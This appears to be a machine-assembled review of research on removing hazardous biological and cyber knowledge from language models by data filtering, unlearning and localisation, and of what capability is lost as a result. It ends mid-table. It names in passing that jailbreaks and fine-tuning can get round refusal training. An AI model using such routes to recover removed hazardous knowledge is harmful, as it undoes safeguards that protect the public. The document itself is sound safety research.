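# What AI Models Lose When Hazardous Knowledge Is Removed: The Capability Costs of Data Filtering and Unlearning

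## How hazardous knowledge is removed and how the loss is measured

A large language model acquires most of its abilities from the text its developer trains it on. That text comes from the web, scientific archives and public code, so some of it could help a person make a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer system. Most safeguards against such use train the model to refuse certain requests, or screen what goes in and what comes out. A smaller group of methods aims to produce a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge. These methods also make the model less useful for legitimate work, because vaccine researchers need some of the same virology that could help an attacker. Experiments on removal have tried to measure how large this loss is and whom it affects.

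### Pretraining and later training

Developers build a model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by EleutherAI, a non-profit group that releases open models, have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. Later training uses far less data and turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some of them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe pretraining as giving a model its capabilities, more or less indiscriminately, and later training as drawing them out in a form people can use.

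Training a model to refuse hazardous questions probably removes very little of its knowledge. A model that declines a question about a toxin can still hold what it learned about the toxin, and a user may be able to extract it with an adversarial prompt (a "jailbreak") or by fine-tuning, which means briefly training the model further on data the user chooses. The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* that anyone who holds the weights can remove any external safeguard.

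### Three routes to removal

**Pretraining data filtering** removes text on a chosen subject from the corpus before training starts. EleutherAI, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, used it to train models without knowledge that could lead to biological weapons. The team searched more than 400 million documents for about 6,000 terms that rarely occur outside discussions of that knowledge. About 90% of the documents passed without further review. In the full version of the pipeline, documents with two or more of the terms went to a classifier, a small model that the team had trained to tell relevant papers from harmless ones. The screening added less than 1% to the computation required for training. To isolate the filter's effect, the team trained one model on the full corpus and others on filtered versions, keeping every other setting the same. Filters can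 also remove single tokens and leave the rest of a document in place, as Rathi and Radford do.

**Unlearning** means training a finished model further, with the aim of removing chosen knowledge and keeping the rest. This avoids retraining a large model from scratch, which is prohibitively expensive, as Pan and Wang (2026) note in *ICCU*, a paper on handling removal requests that keep arriving after release. The usual point of comparison is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, for a few hundred more steps to disrupt its internal activity on hazardous biology papers and passages on hacking, while holding that activity steady on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

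**Localisation** lets the model learn the hazardous subject but confines the knowledge to a set of parameters that the developer can later delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a small model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In each layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units. Biology articles, 3.7% of the text, could change only the reserved parameters. The researchers switched these parameters off for a sample of the other articles, so that the rest of the network would learn to work without them. When training ended, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

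Localisation also gives the developer two models from one training run, since the version before deletion still has the knowledge. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend this with a removable module for each sensitive subject, so that a developer could switch on virology for one customer and cybersecurity for another. Both methods require training from scratch. Jin and colleagues instead start with a finished "mixture of experts" model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. They add new sub-networks, move the hazardous knowledge into them, and remove them before release.

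Measuring how much capability a model loses under any of these methods is of little use without also measuring durability, which is how much further training it takes before the removed knowledge returns. A removal that barely reduces other capabilities still has little value if an hour of fine-tuning reverses it.

### Hazardous knowledge and its stand-ins

Few people would want a model that knows no biology, so experimenters have to decide which parts to remove. Li and colleagues sort knowledge by level of hazard. The fact that mitochondria power the cell is at the harmless end of their scale, and a recipe for smallpox is at the other. Expert virology, such as the laboratory protocols for reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence, is in between. Their scale for computer security runs from knowing what ransomware is, through reverse engineering, to being able to attack a power grid.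 They aim both their test and their unlearning at the middle of each scale because they expect a model without that knowledge to be of little use for the most hazardous tasks.

Another reason they left out the most dangerous material was that a public set of questions and answers about real weapons would help the people it was meant to hinder. They instead wrote questions about its precursors, its components and closely related topics. Subject experts then removed any question they thought sensitive, two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped assess the set against US export controls. Working with such stand-ins also let EleutherAI be fairly transparent about its data and results, because the knowledge it filtered out is not unsafe in itself.

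Some experiments remove a stand-in subject that is further from any weapon. Rathi and Radford removed medicine, and Shilov and colleagues removed biology, because neither team had the resources to train models large enough for a test to detect a dangerous capability. Their results apply to weapons-related virology only if it can be separated from related subjects about as easily as medicine can be separated from biology, or biology from the rest of an encyclopedia.

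### WMDP and MMLU

Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every one.

| Part of WMDP | Questions | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | Enhanced pandemic pathogens (233), dual-use virology (228), viral vectors (228), ways of widening access to pathogens (135); the rest on past bioweapons and on reconstructing and editing viruses |
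| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits (about 1,240), carrying out an attack (272), background knowledge (271), keeping control of a machine afterwards (182) |
| Chemistry | 408 | General knowledge of the compounds (127), synthesis (78), deployment (65), and smaller groups on purchase, purification and avoiding detection |

Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker. A high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because the model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working sequence of steps.

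The usual test of everything a model should keep is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Students gathered its 15,908 questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing examination and questions for undergraduate courses. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The test set contains 14,079 of them, with at least 100 for each subject. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that experts would score about 90%.

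In both tests, the model receives a question with options A to D, and the letter it gives the highest probability counts as its answer. A model that guesses will get 25%, the chance level. Whatever their weaknesses, the two tests remain the standard pair. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, an unlearning paper from November 2026, still uses WMDP accuracy to measure removal and MMLU accuracy to measure what survives.

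### Where the loss falls

The target domain is the subject to be removed, which many papers call the forget domain or forget set. The retained domain is everything the model should keep, and the adjacent domain is the part of it closest to the target. General cost is a loss of ability across broad subjects and tasks unrelated to the target, and adjacent cost is a loss of ability in the adjacent domain.

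The two costs need separate figures because an average can hide one of them. A subject with 100 questions makes up 0.7% of MMLU. If a model fell from 90% to guessing on that subject and changed nowhere else, its overall score would drop by less than half a point. There is also some evidence that damage tends to appear first in the adjacent domain. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They observed that an over-aggressive filter mainly harmed performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, and they chose between their filters on that basis.

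Experimenters draw the boundary in different places:

| Work | Target domain | Adjacent domain | Broader check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | Virology, college biology, computer security and college computer science in MMLU | All of MMLU; a test of conversation |
| Chen and colleagues | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemistry and biology questions in MMLU | Prose, code, mathematics, all of MMLU |
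| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Biology | Other sciences and the humanities |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | Culture, geography, history and society |

So biology is the target in one experiment and a neighbouring subject in another. Li and colleagues count a lower score on MMLU's virology questions as damage, while Rathi and Radford class those questions as medicine and count a lower score as success. The measured loss in neighbouring subjects therefore depends partly on where the experimenters drew the line between target and neighbour, and two such measurements are comparable only if the line is in roughly the same place.

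Losses in general capability matter mainly because they make developers less likely to adopt a safeguard. A developer under competitive pressure would find it hard to justify a safeguard that made its model noticeably worse at coding or reasoning, since customers could switch to another model. EleutherAI similarly argues that filtering will spread widely only if it has minimal effect on unrelated knowledge.

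Adjacent cost affects fewer people. Roland and colleagues give the example of vaccine manufacture, which draws on some of the same knowledge as developing biological weapons. Li and colleagues warn that unlearning cybersecurity knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general capabilities. They suggest serving the reduced model to the public and the full model to approved users such as virologists and security professionals. Legitimate researchers who lack approval, or who rely on downloading an open model, would still bear any adjacent cost.

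### Three ways to express the loss

Researchers measure the loss from unlearning by comparing the same model before and after the procedure. For filtering, they compare the filtered model with a matching one trained on the unfiltered corpus. They must also decide what replaces the removed text. Chen and colleagues drew on a larger pool of documents so that both corpora had the same number of examples. Shilov and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed, so their filtered models trained more on the remaining subjects. With a design like this, filtering can make a model slightly better at general knowledge.

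The simplest measure is the fall in accuracy in percentage points. It is easy to read, but a point lost near chance counts the same as one lost near the top of the scale.

The second measure corrects for guessing by giving the share of above-chance accuracy that the model keeps:

share kept = (accuracy after − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

In an invented example, a small model scores 31% on a four-choice virology test before removal and 28% after it. Chance is 25%, so the model started only six points above chance and kept (28 − 25) / (31 − 25), or half, of the ability the test could measure. A stronger model that falls from 75% to 72% also loses three points, but it keeps 47/50, or 94%, of its measurable ability.

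Chen and colleagues use the same arithmetic when they report that their filter cut performance on hazardous questions by 33%. Accuracy fell 2.9 points, from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is a third of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat chance. The relative figure is the better guide to how much knowledge the filter removed, but it also magnifies noise. The margin of error on each score, 0.4 points, is nearly 5% of those 8.7 points.

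The third measure is the model's loss on text it did not train on, which requires no test questions. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. It is measured in nats, and higher is worse. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token. Loss shows differences even in models too small to beat chance on an exam. Rathi and Radford tried multiple-choice tests on their smaller models and found the unfiltered ones too weak to give any signal.

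Raw loss is hard to interpret, however. As Shilov and colleagues explain, bringing it down from 10 to 9 takes far less data and computation than bringing it down from 3 to 2. They and others therefore convert it into training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training uses. The researchers train several unfiltered models of increasing size and fit a curve to their results, typically of the form

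loss = α × C^(−β)

where C is compute and α and β are constants that come from the fit. They then read the curve backwards to find how much compute an unfiltered model would need to end up with the filtered model's loss. Suppose that β is 0.05. A filtered model whose loss is 1% higher than its twin's then matches an unfiltered model trained with 18% less compute, and a loss 10% higher matches one trained with 85% less. Small differences in loss can stand for large differences in training.

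Researchers report the drop in training efficiency in different forms. Roland and colleagues give a compute ratio, the fraction of its training run that the unfiltered model needed to reach the filtered model's loss. Shilov and colleagues give a percentage penalty. Rathi and Radford give a compute slowdown, the filtered model's compute divided by the compute the unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. A ratio of 0.5, a penalty of 50% and a slowdown of 2 all describe the same drop in efficiency, although Roland and colleagues fit their curve to successive stages of a single run, while the other two teams fit theirs to separate models of different sizes. The goal is a large slowdown on the target domain, and a slowdown of 1 on the retained domain would mean no drop in efficiency there. Held-out loss is only a proxy for usefulness in both domains, since a model that predicts biology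 papers a little less well may or may not be worse at helping a biologist.

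## Theoretical reasons to expect a large or a small cost

Removing hazardous knowledge can damage other abilities in four ways. A filter can remove harmless documents by mistake. Any filter also leaves less text to train on. Hazardous and harmless knowledge can share internal representations, the patterns of activity in which a network encodes what it has learned, so changing one disturbs the other. Finally, much hazardous knowledge is dual-use, meaning that legitimate users want the same facts an attacker would.

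| Channel of loss | Affects filtering? | Affects unlearning? | Would a better classifier cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken removal | Yes | Only if the texts chosen for forgetting include harmless ones | Yes |
| Smaller corpus | Yes | No | Partly; replacement text also helps |
| Shared representations | Hardly | Yes | No |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | No |

### Mistaken removal and the smaller corpus

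Hazardous documents are rare, so even an accurate filter can remove more harmless text than hazardous text. Suppose 0.1% of a corpus of 400 million documents is hazardous, and a filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents but also flags 1% of the rest. The filter then removes 380,000 hazardous documents and about 4 million harmless ones. A classifier is most likely to confuse hazardous text with text on neighbouring subjects, so losing these harmless documents should mainly weaken the model on those subjects and hardly affect its general capabilities.

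Developers may also prefer to remove too much. EleutherAI deliberately over-filtered to miss as little as possible. Its simpler filter, which used only the list of terms, removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In the last phase of training, the same list removed 9.36% of documents, and adding the classifier cut that to 4.96%. EleutherAI regards better classification as a solvable engineering problem.

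Shilov and colleagues call obtaining good labels at scale a critical challenge for filtering. Anthropic had no labelled documents for evaluating its filters, so it had a language model write both the harmful and the harmless examples. Label errors may matter less in larger training runs, since Rathi and Radford found that filtering can tolerate noisy labels when pretraining uses enough compute.

Shrinking the corpus should matter little for general ability. If loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.05, training on 8.4% less text raises loss by less than half a percent. The effect is larger when a developer cuts back the text on a whole subject. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered for hazardous content and also cut several biology-related datasets by about half, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). If a model's loss on biology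 depended only on the amount of biology it read, halving that amount would raise the loss by 3.5% at the same exponent. The real increase is probably smaller, because other text also helps a model predict biology.

Developers can compensate for lost text. EleutherAI trained its filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the data, so that every model saw the same number of tokens. It also replaced the removed documents with others that contained listed terms but had passed the classifier, which kept the share of scientific text roughly steady. This design measures the capability lost after compensation, so a developer who only deleted the flagged documents could lose more.

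### Shared representations

A network has to encode far more features (concepts it can recognise) than it has dimensions to put them in, so features end up sharing directions in its activity. Researchers call this superposition. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, measure the entanglement of a feature by its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement of feature i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

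Each v is a vector of length 1 in its feature's direction. If a feature's entanglement is 0, editing it does not affect any other feature. If it is 0.8, moving the network's activity one unit along the feature also moves that activity 0.8 units along some other feature, even if the two are unrelated in meaning.

Some entanglement is unavoidable when a network has more features than dimensions. With N features in M dimensions, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two features cannot fall below √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)). Li, Chen and colleagues trained a toy network with 12 features in 4 dimensions, for which this minimum is 0.43, and the features typically came out at around 0.8. For 100,000 features in 1,024 dimensions, the minimum is only 0.03. Wide networks therefore have room to keep subjects apart, though training may not use it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) suggests that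 larger models may lose less. It alternated ordinary training on a filtered corpus with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. As model size grew, this method could make medicine harder to relearn with a smaller increase in loss on retained text.

The toy experiment also showed that a feature becomes more entangled as it gets rarer in the training data. If this carries over to real models, knowledge about enhancing pathogens would be harder to unlearn cleanly, because text about it is rare in any web corpus. Filtering should do little damage for the same reason, since few documents need to be removed. But a filter that misses some of them could leave a weak, heavily entangled trace of the subject that later unlearning cannot remove cleanly, though nobody seems to have tested this.

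Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, ran a controlled test of whether entanglement causes damage. They trained six models on English Wikipedia and applied the localisation method of Shilov and colleagues for between 0% and 100% of the training steps. As a side effect, this method moves the representations of biology away from those of other subjects. They wanted only that effect, so they did not delete the reserved parameters afterwards. They then unlearned biology in all six models and compared the damage at the same level of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 nats in the loss on biology.

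The least entangled models lost about a quarter as much on retained text as the most entangled one, both under RMU and under a variant of gradient ascent (training in reverse, so that the model gets worse at the unwanted text). Under another method the advantage was only 1.3-fold, and the error bars overlapped. RMU did so little damage to retained text in absolute terms that a fourfold difference may not matter much in practice. The damage was greater in the adjacent domain than in distant subjects, partly because the unlearning methods had no examples from the adjacent domain to protect. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the change in training may have altered other properties of the models besides entanglement. Still, *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also supports the conclusion that less entanglement makes unlearning less damaging. It found that separating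 the representations of unwanted and retained text before any unlearning improved the results of an ordinary unlearning method applied afterwards.

Filtering mostly avoids this channel, since a network that never learned a subject has nothing to disentangle.

### Dual use

Even a perfect filter would hurt legitimate users of dual-use knowledge, because they want the facts that it removes. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model without detailed knowledge of software vulnerabilities may also fail to recognise similar weaknesses in new code, including code it writes itself. Better methods cannot avoid these losses, so a developer can only decide who gets the knowledge or judge that the loss is worth accepting.

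### The case for a small cost

Hazardous facts are narrow, so a model that has never read which mutations a laboratory found in a strain of bird flu should predict a contract, or a chapter on cell biology, about as well as a model that has. EleutherAI suspects that scientific and engineering knowledge of this sort is precise and comes from a small subset of the training documents, and that filtering can therefore keep it out of a model durably. If so, the model should also lose little other capability, because little else depends on those documents.

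EleutherAI proposed this partly to explain why its own positive results seemed to conflict with two experiments on offensive and harmful text. In one, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (*Safety Pretraining*, 2025) scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections. They fine-tuned each model on harmless mathematics problems and then measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The rate was 38.8% for the model trained on everything and 43.8% for the one trained only on text scored 0. Adding harmful material back, rewritten in an educational style, lowered the rate to 33.6%, and examples of refusals and moral lessons brought it down to 20.0%. Maini and colleagues infer that a model that has never seen unsafe material does not learn how to respond to it.

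The other experiment is the main part of the work by Li, Chen and colleagues. They held the amount of clean web text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abuse, to the training data of models with a billion parameters. At 10% 4chan, the model's output was more toxic than that of the clean model, 49.5 against 41.4 on a 100-point scale. The order reversed once the researchers steered the models away from toxicity by shifting their internal activity:

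| Model | Steering | Toxicity | Loss on ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |

After steering, the model trained on 4chan data was less toxic and better at predicting ordinary text. When 4chan data exceeded 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again. Li, Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit to reduced entanglement. They argue that with more toxic examples, the model represents toxicity along a more separate direction, which researchers can suppress with less damage to everything else.

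EleutherAI reconciles these findings with its own by separating knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies such as writing abuse or complying with harmful requests. A model can learn to be abusive from ordinary text, however carefully a developer filters, because abuse requires no specialist information. Reciting a laboratory protocol, however, requires knowing its details.

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) provides some independent support. An objective designed for hazardous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, while one that targeted toxicity separately at several depths of the network reduced it by 6–24%. This suggests that models encode hazardous knowledge and toxicity differently, although the evidence is about unlearning, not filtering.

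The hypothesis seems plausible, but EleutherAI formed it after seeing the results and presents it as speculation. The experiments it reconciles differ in model size and measure of success as well as in the kind of text removed. EleutherAI made the comparison somewhat more direct by attacking the models of Maini and colleagues itself, and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. A cleaner test would remove a body of facts and a propensity from the same corpus and attack both models in the same way. The two categories, facts and propensities, also leave out skills such as debugging a program, which a model builds up from very many documents.

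### The rebuilding argument

The main argument for a large cost is that a capable model could work out what it was never taught. Barez and colleagues distinguish single pieces of knowledge from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces. A model that has lost a chemical synthesis route might reconstruct it from the chemistry it retains. People worked out all of this knowledge once, and a model would need the same reasoning to do so again as it needs to be useful for ordinary science. Narrow removal would then do little harm to the model's other abilities but also little to stop it from rebuilding the hazardous knowledge, while removal thorough enough to prevent rebuilding would have to take out a good part of general biology and chemistry.

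The best-known experimental support comes from *Connecting the Dots* (2024). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between known cities and five places with made-up names such as "City 50337". No single statement gave a place away, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 km from it. The model could then often name the place's country or a typical food there without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them. Both models were unreliable, especially on complex structures, but they were much weaker than current models.

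The experiment is a limited guide to hazardous knowledge. The model had about 5,000 statements for each place, far more than the scattered hints a filter is likely to leave behind. It had also already learned about Paris and only had to infer that a new label referred to it. To rebuild a removed protocol, a model would have to work out something that appears nowhere in its training data.

Defenders of filtering also reply that many facts about pathogens are accidents of evolution or results of particular experiments, so a model cannot derive them from general principles without a laboratory. Where reasoning could produce them, it would be slower and more error-prone than recall, and a novice would struggle to notice the errors. Barez and colleagues describe rebuilding removed knowledge mostly as a possibility and do not measure how often it happens. EleutherAI's filtered models stayed close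 to guessing on hazardous biology while keeping their general abilities. But EleutherAI stopped training once its unfiltered model reached 50% on the biology part of WMDP, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason far better.

EleutherAI found that its filtered models could still use hazardous information placed in the prompt, so a model that can search the web may not need to reconstruct the knowledge that filtering removed. A developer who tried to prevent this by filtering alone would have to remove so much background knowledge that the model could no longer understand what it found, which would make it much less useful for legitimate science. EleutherAI's alternative, restricting sensitive databases to trusted users, does not work for a model that people have downloaded.

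Much of the disagreement is about the standard that removal has to meet. Reducing a model to guessing on WMDP is a fairly modest goal. Making it useless to a determined novice with a search engine is much harder, and anyone with that goal will reasonably expect the model to lose much more capability. The expected loss also depends on how precise the filter is and what replaces the removed text, so failure with a crude filter would not show that precise removal is impossible.

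### Why cybersecurity should be harder to separate

Knowledge about pathogens consists largely of particular facts that most other subjects don't require. Attacking a computer system depends more on skill. Finding a vulnerability means reading code closely and working out how it behaves on unexpected input, which programmers also do when they fix bugs. As an example of a capability that returns after removal, Barez and colleagues describe a model rebuilding exploits from basic programming concepts. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove much of the programming text that makes a model commercially valuable.

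Trial and error can make up for missing knowledge more easily in cybersecurity than in biology. A model with access to a computer can run a candidate exploit, read the error message and try again, but testing a guess about a biological virus requires a laboratory. Labelling is also harder in cybersecurity, because the same description of a flaw can be used to exploit it or to patch it, and a classifier cannot determine the reader's intent from the text alone.

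Some cybersecurity knowledge does resemble pathogen knowledge, because it consists of precise facts found in relatively few documents, such as the details of a particular vulnerability or the commands of an attack tool. Filtering might remove these facts with little loss of other capabilities, including the general ability to find flaws. Chemistry is probably somewhere in between, since a synthesis route is a specific fact but the reaction rules behind it appear throughout chemistry textbooks.

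### What experiments should find

These arguments make different predictions about the measurements:

- If mistaken removal causes most of the loss, a more precise filter should reduce adjacent cost without letting more hazardous knowledge through. Removing single tokens should do better than removing whole documents.
- If the smaller corpus is to blame, adding general biology text should restore most of the lost ability in biology.
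- If shared representations matter, unlearning should cost more than filtering when both remove the same amount of knowledge. The damage should be worst in the adjacent domain.
- The dual-use cost should persist even with perfect labels. It should appear in the work of virologists and security professionals, and an exam in college biology could miss it.
- If models rebuild missing facts, the gap in hazardous ability between filtered and unfiltered models should narrow as the models become more capable. It should narrow first on problems that allow long reasoning, and last on questions of pure recall.
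- For the same drop in hazardous ability, cybersecurity should show a larger adjacent cost than virology, mainly in programming.

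## Unlearning experiments on finished models

Unlearning is the easiest removal method to study, because a researcher can download an open model and alter it in a few hundred training steps. The experiments support the theoretical predictions that unlearning harms a model's other capabilities more than never having learned the material does, and that the harm falls mainly on closely related subjects. They give less support to the prediction that cybersecurity is harder to separate from other knowledge than virology is.

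### How RMU works

RMU trains a model based on its internal activity rather than the words it produces. As the model processes text, each layer turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it to the next layer. Li and colleagues chose one fairly early layer and trained the model to make that layer's vectors for hazardous text useless to later layers while keeping its vectors for ordinary text the same.

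They began by drawing a random vector u of length 1, which they kept fixed throughout. Multiplying it by a constant c gives a point that has no meaning to the model. The forget term measures how far the vectors for hazardous text are from that point:

forget loss = average over hazardous tokens of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖²

Here h_new(t) is the vector that the model being trained produces for token t at the chosen layer. Reducing this loss pulls every hazardous token towards the same meaningless point. The retain term compares the model with a frozen copy of the original on ordinary text, and penalises any drift:

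retain loss = average over ordinary tokens of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²

Training minimises a weighted sum of the two:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues set α to 1,200, so one unit of squared drift on ordinary text counts as much as 1,200 units of squared distance on hazardous text. They used 350 for Yi-34B and 1,600 for Mixtral-8x7B. They set the constant c to 6.5 for Zephyr and 300 for the other two.

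RMU changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, which are layers 5 to 7 in Zephyr and Mixtral and 13 to 15 in Yi. Within those layers, it adjusts only the feed-forward blocks, where Li and colleagues assume the knowledge is stored. To remove two subjects at once, they alternated between biology and cybersecurity updates.

The direction of the random vector seems to matter little. An earlier version of the method, CUT, pushed the model's activity towards a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding. Further tests showed that the benefit came from making the vectors larger, so Li and colleagues dropped the novice direction. In Yi-34B, the vectors for hazardous text grew sharply after about 200 steps, and later layers apparently cannot process vectors of that size.

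The choice of ordinary text strongly affects how much knowledge the model keeps in the adjacent domain. Li and colleagues had collected general biology papers and programming text for the retain term, but used Wikipedia articles for both subjects instead. RMU worked better when the retained text was clearly different from the hazardous text, because overlapping material retaught the model what the forget term was removing. As a result, very little in the training protects the model's knowledge of virology or computer security.

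### Gradient ascent and preference-style methods

Gradient ascent, the older approach, works on the model's output by minimising log p, where p is the probability the model gives to a passage it should forget.

Ordinary training slows as p approaches 1, but this objective has no lower bound. Reducing p from 1% to 0.01% lowers log p as much as reducing it further to 0.0001%. The method therefore keeps making large updates to suppress passages that the model has already stopped producing. Most of the words in those passages are ordinary, and the parameters that predict them also support grammar and vocabulary in other text.

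*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TOFU, a test in which researchers teach a model about 200 invented authors and then try to make it forget some of them. After gradient ascent, a one-billion-parameter Llama model answered a question about one author's parents by repeating the word "always". The automatic measures scored this as perfect forgetting because the answer had nothing in common with the original.

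A common remedy, gradient difference (GradDiff), adds ordinary training on retained text. The ascent term still tends to dominate the updates. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) instead makes the push fade as forgetting proceeds. It borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but it uses only the worse ones:

NPO loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β), where r = p_new / p_old

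The ratio r is the current probability of the unwanted answer divided by its probability in the original model. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight of 2r^β / (1 + r^β). Both r and the weight start at 1. If each token of a 40-token answer becomes about three times less likely, the whole answer becomes around 10^20 times less likely. With β at 0.1, the weight then falls to about 0.02.

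NPO keeps the model fluent but can leave the knowledge in place. Li, Wang and colleagues asked a model what language another invented author wrote in. Before unlearning, it replied that she typically wrote in English to reach a global audience. Afterwards it replied, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original wording had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still gave the correct language. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so when one wording becomes less likely, others must become more likely, and much of the probability moves to close paraphrases that were already likely. The researchers' method, BS-S, samples the model's high-probability answers to the same questions and adds them to the material to be forgotten.

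### Unlearning compared with never having learned

TOFU's biographies describe invented authors, so researchers can train a second copy of the model without the chosen biographies and use it as an example of clean removal. This is rarely possible with real hazardous knowledge. The table gives Li, Wang and colleagues' results for removing 10% of the authors. Utility, scored from 0 to 1, combines fluency with knowledge of everything else. The retrained model, NPO and BS-S all reached almost the same degree of forgetting (0.57 to 0.59 on the researchers' scale), so their utility scores are directly comparable.

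| Llama model | Utility before removal | Retrained without the authors | NPO | BS-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 3 billion | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Unlearning the biographies reduced capability at every model size, while leaving them out of the training data did not. The argument from shared representations predicts this difference. The gap also narrowed as models got larger, from 0.13 to 0.05 for NPO. This fits the suggestion that larger networks have more room to represent subjects separately, although the comparison covers only three models.

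TOFU is probably an easy case for unlearning, because the model learned the invented biographies in a short round of extra training and no other subject depends on them. But a model learns virology throughout pretraining, alongside the rest of biology.

### The WMDP results of 2024

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open chat models. The table shows percentage accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP (WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Cyber) and on MMLU. MT-Bench tests conversation over several turns, with GPT-4 as the judge.

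| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

All three models came close to the 25% chance level on hazardous questions and lost between one and two points on MMLU. After correction for guessing, their WMDP-Bio scores were 11% to 18% of what they had been before unlearning, and their MMLU scores were at least 95%. Li and colleagues also tested Zephyr on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Its scores on these were similar to its WMDP-Bio scores both before and after unlearning, so the effect extended to more hazardous material than the public test contains.

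The rival methods did much worse on Zephyr:

| Method | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| LLMU, based on gradient ascent | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
| SCRUB, which trains a copy to diverge from the original on target text | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| SSD, which weakens the parameters most specific to the target text | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
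| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |

LLMU lowered the model's MMLU score by 13 points and removed nearly all of its ability to hold a conversation, while lowering its score on each hazardous subject by about four points. The comparison was somewhat unfair to SCRUB and SSD, which came from work on image classifiers. SCRUB is also known to do badly without most of the relevant training data, which nobody had here. Li and colleagues did search over settings for each method, and RMU had the best trade-off throughout. The results show that crude unlearning can greatly reduce a model's general capabilities, but they are weaker evidence of how good the alternatives could have been in 2024.

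### Losses in neighbouring subjects

Li and colleagues also reported scores on four MMLU subjects close to the targets. The percentages in brackets, calculated from those scores, are the share of above-chance accuracy that each model kept.

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 (3%) | 57.2 → 22.3 (none) | 50.0 → 34.3 (37%) |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 (89%) | 88.9 → 84.0 (92%) | 82.6 → 81.3 (98%) |
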